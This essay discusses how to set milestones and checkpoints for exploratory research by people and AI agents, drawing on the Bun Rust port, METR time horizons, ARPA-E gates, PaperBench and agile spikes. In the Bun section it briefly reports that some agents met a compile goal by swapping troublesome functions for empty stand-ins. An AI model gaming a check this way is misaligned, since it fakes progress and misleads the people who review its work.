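# Setting Milestones for Exploratory Research by People and AI Agents

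## What makes a research task hard to divide into milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result named in advance, together with a test for whether the work has reached it. Builders, software firms and research funders all use milestones to track progress on long projects. Milestones fit research poorly because researchers drop many of the ideas they try, and what they learn along the way often changes the question they began with. In such exploratory work, the path, and sometimes the goal, becomes clear only through doing it. Research managers have long faced this problem, and people who hand exploratory research to AI agents now face it daily. These agents are programs built on language models that use tools and carry out long jobs largely on their own.

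Some tasks come with milestones built in. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and until 2026 its developers wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate the Zig code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with about 64 agents working at peak. The old code defined what the new code had to do. Bun's test suite, which makes over a million separate checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so it could test the translation as readily as the original.

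Sumner could therefore track progress by counting files, errors and failing tests. He tried the procedure on three files before having the agents apply it to all 1,448. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. Next the program had to start and print its version number, then its main commands had to run, then the tests had to pass. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

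The other task is an invented example, and its progress can't be counted. A company has a classifier, a program that reads chest X-rays and flags likely pneumonia. It gets 92% of images right at the hospital where the developers built it, but only 81% at a new hospital. A specialist in medical imaging, who has very little time, gives an agent the images, the patient records and the code, and asks it to find out why. It is hard to say what the agent should have after a day, or what half an explanation would be. The cause may lie in the scanners, the patients, the doctors' labels or a bug in the way the hospital exports its files, and nobody can list in advance the steps that will lead to the right one.

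### The vocabulary, on both tasks

"Every test file passes on Linux" is a milestone because Sumner could name it on the first day and a machine could check it. A checkpoint is a moment when someone reviews unfinished work, whether or not a milestone is due. Sumner held checkpoints constantly, since he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions. If the imaging specialist reads the agent's notes after six hours, that is also a checkpoint, even though no result was due by then.

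A gate is a checkpoint that work must pass before it may continue. Sumner's gate came at the end. He refused to merge the new code until every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. Some British health research has harsher gates. *The special nature of research projects* (Mewburn, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) describes studies with "stop go criteria", which let a funder withdraw the money early if the research looks impossible to deliver.

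A dead end is a line of work that the researcher drops because it cannot answer the question. Suppose the hospital agent notices that the classifier's errors cluster in images from a portable bedside scanner. It suspects poor contrast and corrects it, but accuracy barely changes, so the contrast idea is a dead end. The Bun project had false starts, which are milder because work continues on the same route. Two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to overwrite one another's files. Sumner forbade the commands that caused this, and the agents resumed.

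A pivot is a change of method, question or goal in response to what has been learned during the work. Suppose the agent then finds that the portable scanner is used for patients too ill to leave their beds, that their X-rays are full of faint shadows, and that doctors at the new hospital call such shadows pneumonia while doctors at the old one did not. The specialist had asked what was wrong with the classifier, but the better question is now which hospital's labels should count as correct. No plan written on the first day would have included that question. Bun's goal, by contrast, did not change.

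Even a countable milestone needs a good test. When Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, some agents met the goal by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to give the reviewing agents a rule against long comments that excuse a workaround. After the last test passed, users still found 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Sumner acknowledges a conflict of interest, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But this does not affect the counts much, and 19 regressions is a small number for a job of a million new lines.

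### Three reasons why milestones resist advance definition

A risky task can still have clear milestones. Sumner did not expect the Bun port to work at all, and gave himself a week to find out. He could still measure progress exactly by the share of tests that passed. A few days in, that share became high, and he decided to merge the port. The hospital task is hard to divide for three other reasons, which can occur separately in practice.

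One reason a research task is hard to divide into milestones is that the path to its goal is unknown. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The goal is clear and progress is easy to measure, yet two of the most active contributors told METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that most of their time had gone into ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A contributor could set a target time for next month but could not list the ideas that would reach it, and a month spent ruling out six ideas would not improve the time. Yin's *Goal-Oriented Research is Its Own Discipline* describes the same problem at a start-up. Improving an evaluation score by some percentage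 is a different kind of milestone from building a feature that a customer asked for, because the improvement may first need a change of method and weeks of studying model outputs. Yin calls the criterion of success in such work "real but distant".

Sometimes a research project's goal is unsettled. Mewburn and her co-authors, who write about managing academic projects, give her PostAc project as an example. It began as an idea for a single paper on academic job advertisements, then grew to cover all job advertisements, and over a decade became six research projects and two commercial ventures. A first-year milestone such as "finish coding the academic advertisements" would have measured progress towards a single paper, though the project had become much larger. Mewburn and her colleagues add that many university systems still assume a project has five stages (initiation, planning, execution,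 monitoring and closure), so researchers have to promise fixed deliverables whether or not they believe in them.

The remaining difficulty is that the value of an intermediate result may become clear only later, even when the measurement is precise. METR let six AI models work on the speedrun by themselves, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run, and two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to have made the training faster. Careful checking showed that the gains were random noise, so a supervisor who had accepted them as milestones would have recorded progress that had not happened. A result that looks like a failure can also turn out to matter most.

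All three difficulties appear in the hospital task. The path is unknown. The goal is settled for the first day, but "find out why" leaves open what would count as an explanation, and whether the company wants an explanation or a repair. The discovery about the labels means the company has to choose. The most serious difficulty is that the value of the work shows late. At the end of the first day, the agent has found a cluster of errors around one scanner and tried a contrast correction that did nothing. A reviewer with a list of expected results would count the day as lost, but two days later the cluster has led the agent to the bedridden patients, and through them to the labels. It is hard to see what test, written on the first morning, would have given the agent credit for finding the cluster.

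### Why a supervisor wants to look before the end

Although milestones are awkward here, there is a case for supervisors not waiting until the finished report, partly because agents' tasks have become so long.

The usual measure of how long a task AI agents can complete is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about sixteen hours, and warned that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on the task suite that METR (2026) introduced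 in January.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard a task is, in human hours, and not how long an agent can work unsupervised, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The estimates are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly as hard as each other for an AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The figure is also for 50% success, which Marcus calls a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI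 progress*. On METR's chart for 80% success, the same Mythos model stands at about 4 hours.

The most important caveat for exploratory work is that METR chose tasks that are self-contained, well specified and open to automatic scoring, which makes them much more like the Bun port than the hospital task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, partly addresses this with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models kept improving where a machine can check the answer but lagged where someone has to use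 judgement, as in most of the hospital task.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, requires 80% success instead and gets task lengths of roughly 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour. The 16-minute figure is so much shorter than the 16-hour one because it covers messy work among colleagues at 80% success, while the 16-hour figure covers clean tasks at 50% success, timed by people new to the material. Together, the figures describe an agent that can be left to work for a very long time but will quite often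 return wrong results.

A wrong final result is hard to spot, especially when there is a lot of work to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix. Sumner asked how anyone reviews a change that adds a million lines, and his answer was to rely on the test suite, on other agents whose only job was to find faults, and on fixing the procedure instead of the code. The imaging specialist has no test suite. She gets a forty-page report that ends with a plausible cause, and to trust it she must retrace the choices that led to that conclusion.

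Those choices build on one another. Suppose that in its first hour the hospital agent drops every patient whose record lacks a follow-up visit, because the code runs more smoothly without them. The sickest patients are the most likely to lack one. Every comparison over the next three days then leaves out many of the patients who matter most, and the agent may well conclude that the scanners are at fault. Someone reading the notes on the first evening could have caught the mistake, but by the third evening, fixing it means repeating the whole run. That can be expensive, since the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices.

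If agents are cheaper than experts, the specialist could start ten runs and keep the best. That could work for Bun, because she could use the tests to choose the best run. For the hospital, she would have to read all ten reports to choose one.

### Four answers

There are good reasons to check exploratory research early, but it is not obvious what to check, and people who plan uncertain work have responded in four ways. Defenders of milestones fixed in advance want the supervisor and researcher to agree on measurable results before the work begins, and to stop work that misses them. Critics from agile software development and design argue that such a plan commits everyone when they know least, and they prefer short rounds of work in which each result reshapes the next round. Some economists favour picking capable researchers, tolerating their early failures and judging them on what they have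 achieved after a long period of freedom. Managers of uncertain projects would keep the milestones but have each one settle a question, so that a clear "no" counts as progress.

Their disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can address. Does the prospect of a scheduled review make researchers take fewer risks? Will an AI agent that nobody interrupts persist with a difficult line of research, or will it move to something easier at the first setback? Can a reviewer judge unfinished research well enough to justify the hour it takes, and if so, when should the review take place?

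## The case for milestones fixed in advance

The best-known defence of advance milestones comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA pays universities, companies and laboratories to try things that private investors will not back, and it expects many of them to fail. It therefore has good reason to fix tests of success beforehand, so that it can find the failures before it has spent much money on them.

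George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research programme, and DARPA still asks them about every programme it considers. Under the current wording in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, proposers must state their aim without jargon and explain how people pursue it today and where current practice falls short. They must also explain what is new in their approach, why it should work, who would care if it did, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The last question requires them to name the "mid-term and final 'exams'" that will show whether the work is succeeding.

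The question about exams creates the milestones. A team that picks its test after seeing its results can always find one it passes. If a supervisor had required at the start that a speedrun gain hold up over repeated runs, they would have had no reason to count the gains that METR found to be noise. This kind of exam also specifies only the result, so the team can try six approaches and drop five without missing a milestone. Teams can therefore set milestones in advance even when the path is unknown, provided that someone can state the goal as a measurement.

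### From a technical target to a decision

The most detailed public account of how this works concerns ARPA-E, an agency the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA and has run since 2009. The account comes from the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) and from *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), by Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues. The two sources are not independent, because all four of these researchers worked on the earlier review.

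An ARPA-E programme starts with a program director, a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for about three years. The director looks for a technical problem that others have neglected, spends up to 18 months discussing it with researchers and companies, and proposes a programme with a measurable target. A 2010 programme on grid electricity storage, for example, was open to any battery chemistry but funded only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

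The director then has a lot of freedom in choosing projects. Outside reviewers score the proposals, but about half of the projects ARPA-E funded would have been rejected if it had simply taken the highest scores. When two proposals had the same average score, directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about more. Azoulay and colleagues connect this willingness to take risks to the agency's power to end projects that perform badly, which lets it start more doubtful ones.

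Before work begins, the team and the director agree on a budget, a length and a set of technical milestones. The average award is $2.3 million, and projects start with planned lengths of six months to four years. Every quarter the team reports its progress and meets the director, who rates the project green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track, and yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover. Red means it has missed a major milestone, which ARPA-E calls a "go/no-go" milestone, and may not recover.

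When a team misses a milestone, the director first tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team can lower, postpone or drop it. If the team met its target too easily, the director may make later ones harder. The milestones are therefore fixed in advance only in the sense that everyone starts with a definite list. ARPA-E added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of its projects. No rule ends a project automatically, even after two quarters in a row rated red. The director weighs the reasons and recommends continuing, changing the plan or stopping. ARPA-E had stopped 25 of the 440 projects that the National Academies examined. The quarterly reviews of milestones and work plans continue, according to *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments* (Bennet, 2026), and the agency has now funded more than 1,000 projects.

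It is hard to say how much of the agencies' success comes from the milestones. DARPA's own emphasis on them has varied. Heilmeier, and later Tony Tether, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2008, emphasised go/no-go reviews. Under Tether, DARPA ended projects that missed their milestones. In the 1960s and 1990s, its managers relied more on finding the right people. The computer network that grew into the internet, probably DARPA's most famous success, dates from the 1960s. Azoulay and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the rate of one-in-a-thousand successes in time to help a government decide on a budget.

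They say the model applies only to missions with quantifiable goals and sub-goals, which rules out most basic research. Their example of a poor fit is the BRAIN Initiative, a US health research programme that aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. The NanoGPT speedrun would qualify because its goal is a time in minutes. The hospital task would qualify only if the specialist replaced "find out why" with something like "reach 90% accuracy at the new hospital". The agent's discovery about the labels would then make that target meaningless, because the two hospitals disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

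### The arithmetic of stopping early

When the goal is measurable, the argument for gates rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a project has three stages: a feasibility study that costs 10 units, a prototype that costs 30 and a full-scale build that costs 60. Four projects in ten pass the gate after the feasibility study, and six in ten of those pass the gate after the prototype. If a funder starts 100 such projects, the costs are as follows.

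| Stage | Cost per project | Projects that reach it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prototype | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Full-scale build | 60 | 24 | 1,440 |
| All stages | 100 | | 3,640 |

The average project costs 10 + (0.4 × 30) + (0.4 × 0.6 × 60) = 36.4 units instead of 100. The funder loses 10 units on a project that fails the feasibility gate.

Gates also change which projects are worth starting. Only 24 of the 100 projects reach the end. Without gates, the funder spends 10,000 units to get those 24, so each success must be worth at least 417 units to justify the programme. With gates, each need only be worth 152. A funder with gates can therefore back ideas that would otherwise waste money, which is why defenders of gates see them as a way to take more risk. Economists call this a real option, because a small payment now buys the right, but not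 the duty, to spend more later. This flexibility is worth more when the payoff is more uncertain.

The saving depends heavily on the order of the stages. If the most expensive stage came first, with costs of 60, 30 and 10 units and the same chances of passing, the 100 projects would cost 7,440 units, and most of the saving would be lost. A good plan therefore starts with the cheapest test that could end the project. Sumner did this when he gave himself a week to see whether the Bun port would work at all.

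The calculation overstates the benefit of gates in two ways. It assumes that researchers without a gate would keep spending until the money ran out, though many would drop a hopeless project on their own. It also leaves out the time that reviews take, since someone has to prepare for each one and someone qualified has to judge it.

### What a wrong stop costs

The calculation so far assumes that every gate decision is correct. Suppose instead that the feasibility gate sometimes stops one of the 24 projects that would have succeeded. Each mistake saves the 90 units that the project still needed but loses the value of its success. If a success is worth 500 units, the net loss is 410 units per mistake. Gates save 6,360 units across the 100 projects, so the funder could make 15 of these mistakes and still do better than a funder with no gates.

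If a success is worth 2,000 units, each mistake loses 1,910 units, and the fourth wipes out the saving. A gate that wrongly stops one sound project in six would then be worse than no gate. The version of Heilmeier's questions in the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2017) asks about "the risks and the payoffs". The payoffs belong there because how strict a gate should be depends on what the funder would lose by stopping a project that would have worked.

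This is awkward for agencies such as DARPA, because they exist to find the rare project whose success makes up for all the failures. The more valuable that success would be, the more accurate the decisions at each milestone need to be, and the best ideas may well be the hardest to judge early.

ARPA-E's ratings suggest that such mistakes are a real danger. Of the quarters that directors rated red, 34% were followed by a better rating in the next quarter, and some projects with several red quarters in a row ran to their full length. A rule that stopped every project at its first red rating would have ended all of these projects early. A better rating doesn't prove that a project was sound, since the director may have improved it by easing the milestone. The figures are still a good argument for letting someone who understands the work decide whether to stop a project, rather than stopping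 it automatically.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, is the most thorough attempt in AI research to divide research into checkable pieces. It asks AI agents to reproduce from scratch the results of 20 machine-learning papers that featured prominently at a leading 2024 conference. Agents were given each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but could not use the authors' code.

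For each paper, engineers and one of its authors wrote a tree-shaped marking scheme. At the top is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Below it are the separate contributions, then the experiments behind each one, and so on. The engineers kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. One item, for example, is whether a program sorts the rewards it receives into 32 bins as the paper describes. Each item at the bottom gets a pass or a fail, and each higher item's score is a weighted average of the items below it.

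The counts for the separate papers add up to 8,316 items, with 69 for one paper and 1,963, nearly a quarter of the total, for another. Of these items, 3,674 are for writing the right code, 4,076 are for running it, and only 566, about 7%, are for matching the paper's results. Items carry different weights, so these shares are not shares of the score. Starace and colleagues included the first two kinds to give credit for partial progress, which is also why a supervisor would want milestones.

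The items let the researchers measure progress hour by hour. The researchers saved copies of the work of OpenAI's o1 model during a 36-hour run and compared it with attempts by people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. The model led at first, mostly stopped improving after an hour, and fell behind the people after about a day. A reviewer who looked in the first few hours would have seen an accurate score but wrongly expected the model to do better than the people.

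Each of these detailed marking schemes took many tens of hours to write, and the team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. Marking an attempt by hand also took an expert tens of hours, so the team had a language model do it for about $66 per attempt. On a measure that combines false passes and missed passes, where 1 is perfect, the automatic marker scored 0.83 when compared with human experts' marks.

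Other researchers have taken up the method. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reuses PaperBench's papers and marking schemes to test how well agents understand and reproduce research. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to antennas, photonics, chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. Its 93 tasks have 3,168 criteria, sorted into three stages: modelling the experiment, running it and validating the claim. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% of the marks but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. The highest average in the original PaperBench study was 26%, which o1 reached when it had extra time and could not stop early, but the tasks are too different for the two figures to show how much agents have improved.

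The breakdown by stage shows how a gate might have worked. Ten systems attempted the 93 tasks, and in 304 of the 930 runs the agent scored at least 80% on both early stages, modelling and execution. Only 53 of those 304 runs (17%) ended in a full reproduction, though that was about twice the 9% rate across all runs. A gate requiring 80% on both stages would also have stopped 27 of the 80 runs that succeeded. Wu and colleagues scored all three stages after the runs had ended, so this is only a rough picture of what a reviewer would have seen along the way.

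### Dividing research before and after it is done

PaperBench shows that people can divide a finished piece of research into hundreds of small results, agree on how to check each one, and give sensible credit for partial work. It is much weaker evidence that a supervisor can divide research that nobody has done yet, which fixing milestones in advance requires.

Starace and colleagues wrote their items with an author who knew how the research had turned out, and they chose only papers that described their methods fully enough for someone else to repeat them. A published paper mostly leaves out the dead ends, so the tree contains the route that worked and few of the routes the researchers tried and dropped. *PAPERBENCHX* relies even more on hindsight, because the expert who builds a task writes the criteria for judging it only after running the experiment successfully. In its survey of related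 work, *NatureBench* (2026) says more generally that benchmarks built from papers have tested agents on reading, reviewing, reproducing or rediscovering what is already known.

Even with hindsight, there is no single correct way to divide the work. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their marking schemes would be "no less valid". Choosing a good division is surely harder for people who don't yet know the answer.

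Some researchers have tried to write criteria that depend less on knowing the answer, though for judging research plans rather than results. *Idea2Plan* (2025) derives questions from an existing plan but leaves out anything specific to it, so any good plan for the same idea should satisfy them. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the grader an expert's solution and a warning that it shows only one possible approach. *PaperGym* (2026) comes closest to separating criteria that require the answer from those that don't. A language model writes some criteria from the research question alone and others from the question and a known answer, and the procedure then merges the two lists and keeps the ten most important. A supervisor at the start of a project could write only the criteria that come from the question alone.

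That would still help the specialist with the hospital task. She could require the agent to reproduce the 92% and 81% accuracy figures before it changes anything, and to account for every patient in both sets of data. Both milestones are quick to check, and the second would have exposed the dropped patients on the first evening. Once the work was finished, she could add many more, such as noticing the cluster around the portable scanner, tracing it to the bedridden patients, and comparing how doctors at the two hospitals use the word pneumonia. An agent that met these later ones would have solved the problem, but she could not have written any of them on the first morning.

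## The agile and design critique of phased plans

The specialist could not write her best milestones on the first morning because she had to do the work to find out what they were. Software engineers have argued about the same difficulty for more than fifty years, mainly over phase-gated plans, which divide a project into fixed phases with a gate between each phase and the next. In software the phases are usually requirements, design, coding and testing. Critics object that designers do not learn in that order, so a project can pass every early gate on time and still be in serious trouble.

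### Royce's warning

The best-known diagram of a phased plan comes from Winston Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). Its seven steps run from system requirements to operations and include analysis, program design, coding and testing. Later writers named this scheme the waterfall model. Royce wrote that the plan as drawn "is risky and invites failure", although many credit him with recommending it.

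Royce, who had worked on software for spacecraft missions, worried that evidence arrives too late. Until testing, which comes near the end of the project, a team can only analyse, not measure, how fast its program will run and how much storage it will need. If the measurements are bad, a small patch rarely helps. The team has to change the design, and perhaps the requirements, and the project can overrun its schedule or budget by up to 100%.

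Royce still thought the basic approach "fundamentally sound", and he proposed five repairs: a rough program design before the detailed analysis, far more documentation, careful test planning, formal customer involvement, and building any new kind of program twice. On a 30-month project, he suggested, the team might spend ten months on a pilot, a miniature version that goes through every phase, and then deliver the second version. The pilot lets the team settle questions of speed and storage by experiment instead of by human judgement, which Royce thought "invariably and seriously optimistic" on such matters. Sumner's trial on three files served a similar purpose for Bun.

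The specialist could borrow the idea by having the agent go from 200 X-rays to a draft explanation on the first day, then reading the draft and throwing it away. She would see what kind of evidence the agent relies on while that is still easy to correct. But a pilot like this mainly tests whether a design will work, so it helps much less when nobody is sure what the design is for.

### Problems that change as people work on them

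Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973) contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty. Nobody can state a wicked problem fully before working on it. A planner who blames poverty on a weak regional economy needs figures on local industry, while one who blames poor schooling needs figures on schools. The information planners need depends on the remedy they have in mind, so they cannot begin with a phase devoted only to defining the problem. Wicked problems also have no natural end, and planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

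The hospital task is partly like this. When the agent shifts its focus from the scanners to the labels, the problem changes from repairing images to getting two groups of doctors to agree on what pneumonia looks like.

Rittel and Webber give good reasons to distrust an opening definition phase, but little encouragement to proceed by trial and error, because social policies are hard to undo. A city cannot build a motorway to see how well it works and then cheaply remove it. Programmers and AI agents can usually undo a failed attempt, so trial and error is much more reasonable for them.

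*A Rational Design Process* (1986), by David Parnas and Paul Clements, gives seven reasons why no software project goes in an orderly way from requirements to finished program. Clients seldom know exactly what they want, and cannot pass on everything they do know. Designers discover many facts only while building, and some of these force them to change earlier decisions. Even if they had every fact, they could not keep them all in mind. The world changes during the project. People make mistakes. Designers bring favourite ideas that do not follow from the requirements, and to save money they reuse old software that fits imperfectly.

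Better designers could remove some of these causes. An AI agent, for instance, may keep track of more detail than a person can. But even an agent that never made a mistake would have to backtrack, because its clients would be vague, circumstances would change, and some facts, such as the difference between the two hospitals' labels, would appear only during the work.

Parnas and Clements, whose paper is subtitled *How and Why to Fake It*, argue that designers should write the documents that an orderly process would have produced. If information is missing, designers should mark the gap and carry on. If they find a mistake, they should correct it and revise the later documents too, so that the final set reads as though they had planned it that way. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics, where people publish a short, polished proof instead of the tortured one they found first. Readers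 want to understand the program and don't need to relive its discovery. Parnas and Clements do, however, record every alternative they rejected, with the reasons for considering it and for dropping it.

That exception matters more than the rule in experimental research. Earlier failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they do affect how much an experimental result can be trusted. If an agent tries twenty image corrections and reports only the one that raised accuracy, the gain may be luck, and the reader cannot judge that without knowing about the other nineteen. The specialist can accept a tidy final report, but she also needs a research log that includes the failures.

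### What the agile developers kept

In February 2001, 17 software developers met at a ski resort in Utah to find common ground among their "light" methods. They wrote the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), which ranks working software above thorough documentation, responding to change above following a plan, skilled people above formal processes, and cooperating with the customer above negotiating the contract. It adds that documents, plans, processes and contracts still have value.

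The twelve principles behind the Agile Manifesto describe how to act on these preferences. Developers should deliver working software every few weeks, or every couple of months at most. They should welcome new requirements even late in a project, measure progress mainly by working software, and regularly consider how they could work better.

Agile teams still have oversight, and they face more reviews than teams with phased plans. A one-year project with five phases has about five gates, while a team that delivers every two weeks has 26 reviews in the same year, on dates that everyone knows beforehand. The team and its customer set milestones only one round ahead, shortly before the round begins, using what they learned in the last one, rather than deciding in January what the reviewers will see in September.

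Martin Fowler and Jim Highsmith, two of the signatories, explained the principles in *The Agile Manifesto*, an article for Dr. Dobb's. They had often seen teams finish the requirements and design on time, and sometimes the code, yet learn just before delivery that they were in trouble. Royce had made the same complaint three decades earlier. Fowler and Highsmith favour short rounds mainly because they provide "milestones that can't be fudged". They also distinguish delivering from releasing. A project may have nothing ready for the public for a year or more, but the team should still show its product internally every few weeks. A researcher with nothing to publish for a year is in a similar position.

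Scrum, one of the methods represented at that meeting, organises work into sprints, fixed stretches of a few weeks that each end with a demonstration. *Scrum* (2014) describes the sprint as a compromise between developers, who need time to work undisturbed, and managers and customers, who need to see real progress and be able to steer. The method is meant for work with a high share of discovery, creativity or testing, which sounds like research, but it is also meant for systems that people can divide into parts with clean boundaries, and exploratory research often has no such parts.

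### Spikes

In Extreme Programming, another agile method, a team that does not know enough to plan writes a spike. *Create a Spike Solution* (Wells, 1999) defines a spike as a very simple program that explores a possible answer to a hard technical problem and ignores everything else. If a difficulty threatens to hold up the project, two developers spend a week or two on a spike, and they should expect to throw the code away. According to O'Reilly's *Spike Solution*, an extract from a book on the method, teams often use spikes when they cannot estimate how long a feature will take because they have never built anything similar. They experiment until they can make an estimate.

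A spike therefore produces an answer, which may be "no". In an example from James Shore's *The Art of Agile Development*, a customer wanted a feature that Shore thought might work in a certain way, but his spike showed that the relevant internet standard prohibited that approach, so they designed the larger feature differently. Shore advises stopping a spike as soon as you have the answer.

Teams also limit the time. In *Spike*, the training firm Agile Pain Relief suggests one or two days for a pair and adds that nobody can estimate exploratory work. The limit therefore sets how long the team will work before it reconsiders, without predicting when it will have an answer. The specialist could give her agent four hours to find out whether poor contrast explains the errors, although neither knows whether that is enough. If the agent has no answer by then, she decides whether the question is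 worth another four hours.

Agile Pain Relief also recommends spikes only as a last resort. In software, spikes briefly interrupt work that the team measures in another way. Exploratory research may consist almost entirely of spikes, in which case someone has to decide how to judge a month of them.

### What could replace working software

Working software is a good measure of progress because reviewers can watch it run, which makes it hard for a team to pretend it is further along than it is. Customers can try it and notice that they wanted something else. If the money runs out, people may still be able to use what the team has built.

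A round of research that ends in a null result produces nothing to run. After its failed correction, the hospital agent can report that contrast is not the cause, but agile developers distrust written reports as evidence because a document can look finished when the work behind it is unsound. For example, a bug in the correction may have left the images unchanged, which would also have left the accuracy unchanged.

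The natural substitute for working software is the answer to a question that the specialist and the agent agreed on at the start of the round. An answer alone is too easy to fudge, so it needs a demonstration that the test would have found an effect if there had been one.

Suppose the agent takes images from the old hospital, where the classifier scores 92%, and artificially dulls them to match those from the portable scanner. Accuracy falls to 84%, and the agent's correction brings it back to 91%. At the new hospital, the same correction only raises accuracy from 81% to 81.5%. The specialist can understand this result in a minute or two. The correction works on dull images but barely helps at the new hospital, so contrast probably explains little of the gap. She might still object that artificially dulled images differ from poor scans, but that is a specific objection the agent can test.

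An answer can also be sound but useless. Customers quickly notice a feature they don't want, but a series of careful answers to trivial questions can look like steady progress. The specialist's best protection is to ask what the agent would do differently depending on the result. The contrast question passes this test because a "yes" would have led straight to a repair. Comparing five nearly identical contrast settings afterwards would fail it. Barry Boehm's spiral model of software development and the business method called discovery-driven planning organise whole projects around such questions.

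A record of answers would still miss the cluster of errors around the portable scanner, because nobody had asked about it. Each round's report should therefore have room for things the agent noticed but was not looking for. An expert in medical imaging who read one line about the cluster might well have guessed what it meant.

### Coordination and accountability

Defenders of phases can reply that, even if design is not orderly, phases let other people know what to expect and hold someone to a promise.

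Royce demanded documents partly because a designer who has to write a design down must commit to it, and cannot keep saying month after month that he is 90% finished. He thought a 30-page specification was enough to control the purchase of $5 million of hardware, but wanted about 1,500 pages for $5 million of software. He also wanted the customer to make formal commitments at three points before delivery, because people interpret a design differently even after they have agreed on it.

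Parnas and Clements make a similar case, although they think the orderly process never happens. They argue that designers can still use it to decide what to do next, and managers can compare actual progress with it. A familiar process also makes it easier for outsiders to review a project and for managers to move people between projects. Managers who don't know which documents are due and what standard each must meet would have to be "mindreaders".

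This reply is strong when many people are waiting for the result. Suppose the X-ray company has promised the new hospital a better classifier by June, and the hospital has booked staff training around it. The hospital needs to know when the classifier will arrive and what it will do, but agile reviews only set dates. Fowler and Highsmith write in Dr. Dobb's that few, if any, of the successful projects they had examined delivered what was originally planned. That is less reassuring for a partner who relied on the plan than for developers.

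The reply is much weaker for one specialist and one agent in the first few days of a problem, when hardly anyone else depends on the result and there is little to coordinate. She still needs some constraints on the agent, but a fixed time, an agreed question and a complete log provide most of what a phase would. Phases become more useful later, once the company knows that the labels are the problem and has to arrange for doctors at both hospitals to read the same images.

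The agile alternative also has a drawback when the customer is a specialist with only an hour a week to spare. The principles behind the Agile Manifesto call for customers and developers to work together every day, which is much easier to arrange when the customer works down the corridor.

### Agile methods in research groups

Two studies describe what happened when researchers tried Scrum on their own work. *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (Hicks and Foster, 2010) describes how two computer scientists at the University of Maryland reorganised their supervision of about ten doctoral students. They had been meeting each student once or twice a week for a fixed half-hour or hour, which was too long for a quick update and too short for a hard technical problem. A student who got stuck could lose two or three weeks before anyone corrected the situation.

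They replaced the fixed slots with a 15-minute meeting of the whole group, three times a week. Everyone, professors included, said what they had done, what was in their way and what they would do next. Technical discussion happened separately, whenever someone needed it, and lasted from 15 minutes to three hours. The professors could now usually spot a struggling student after a couple of meetings.

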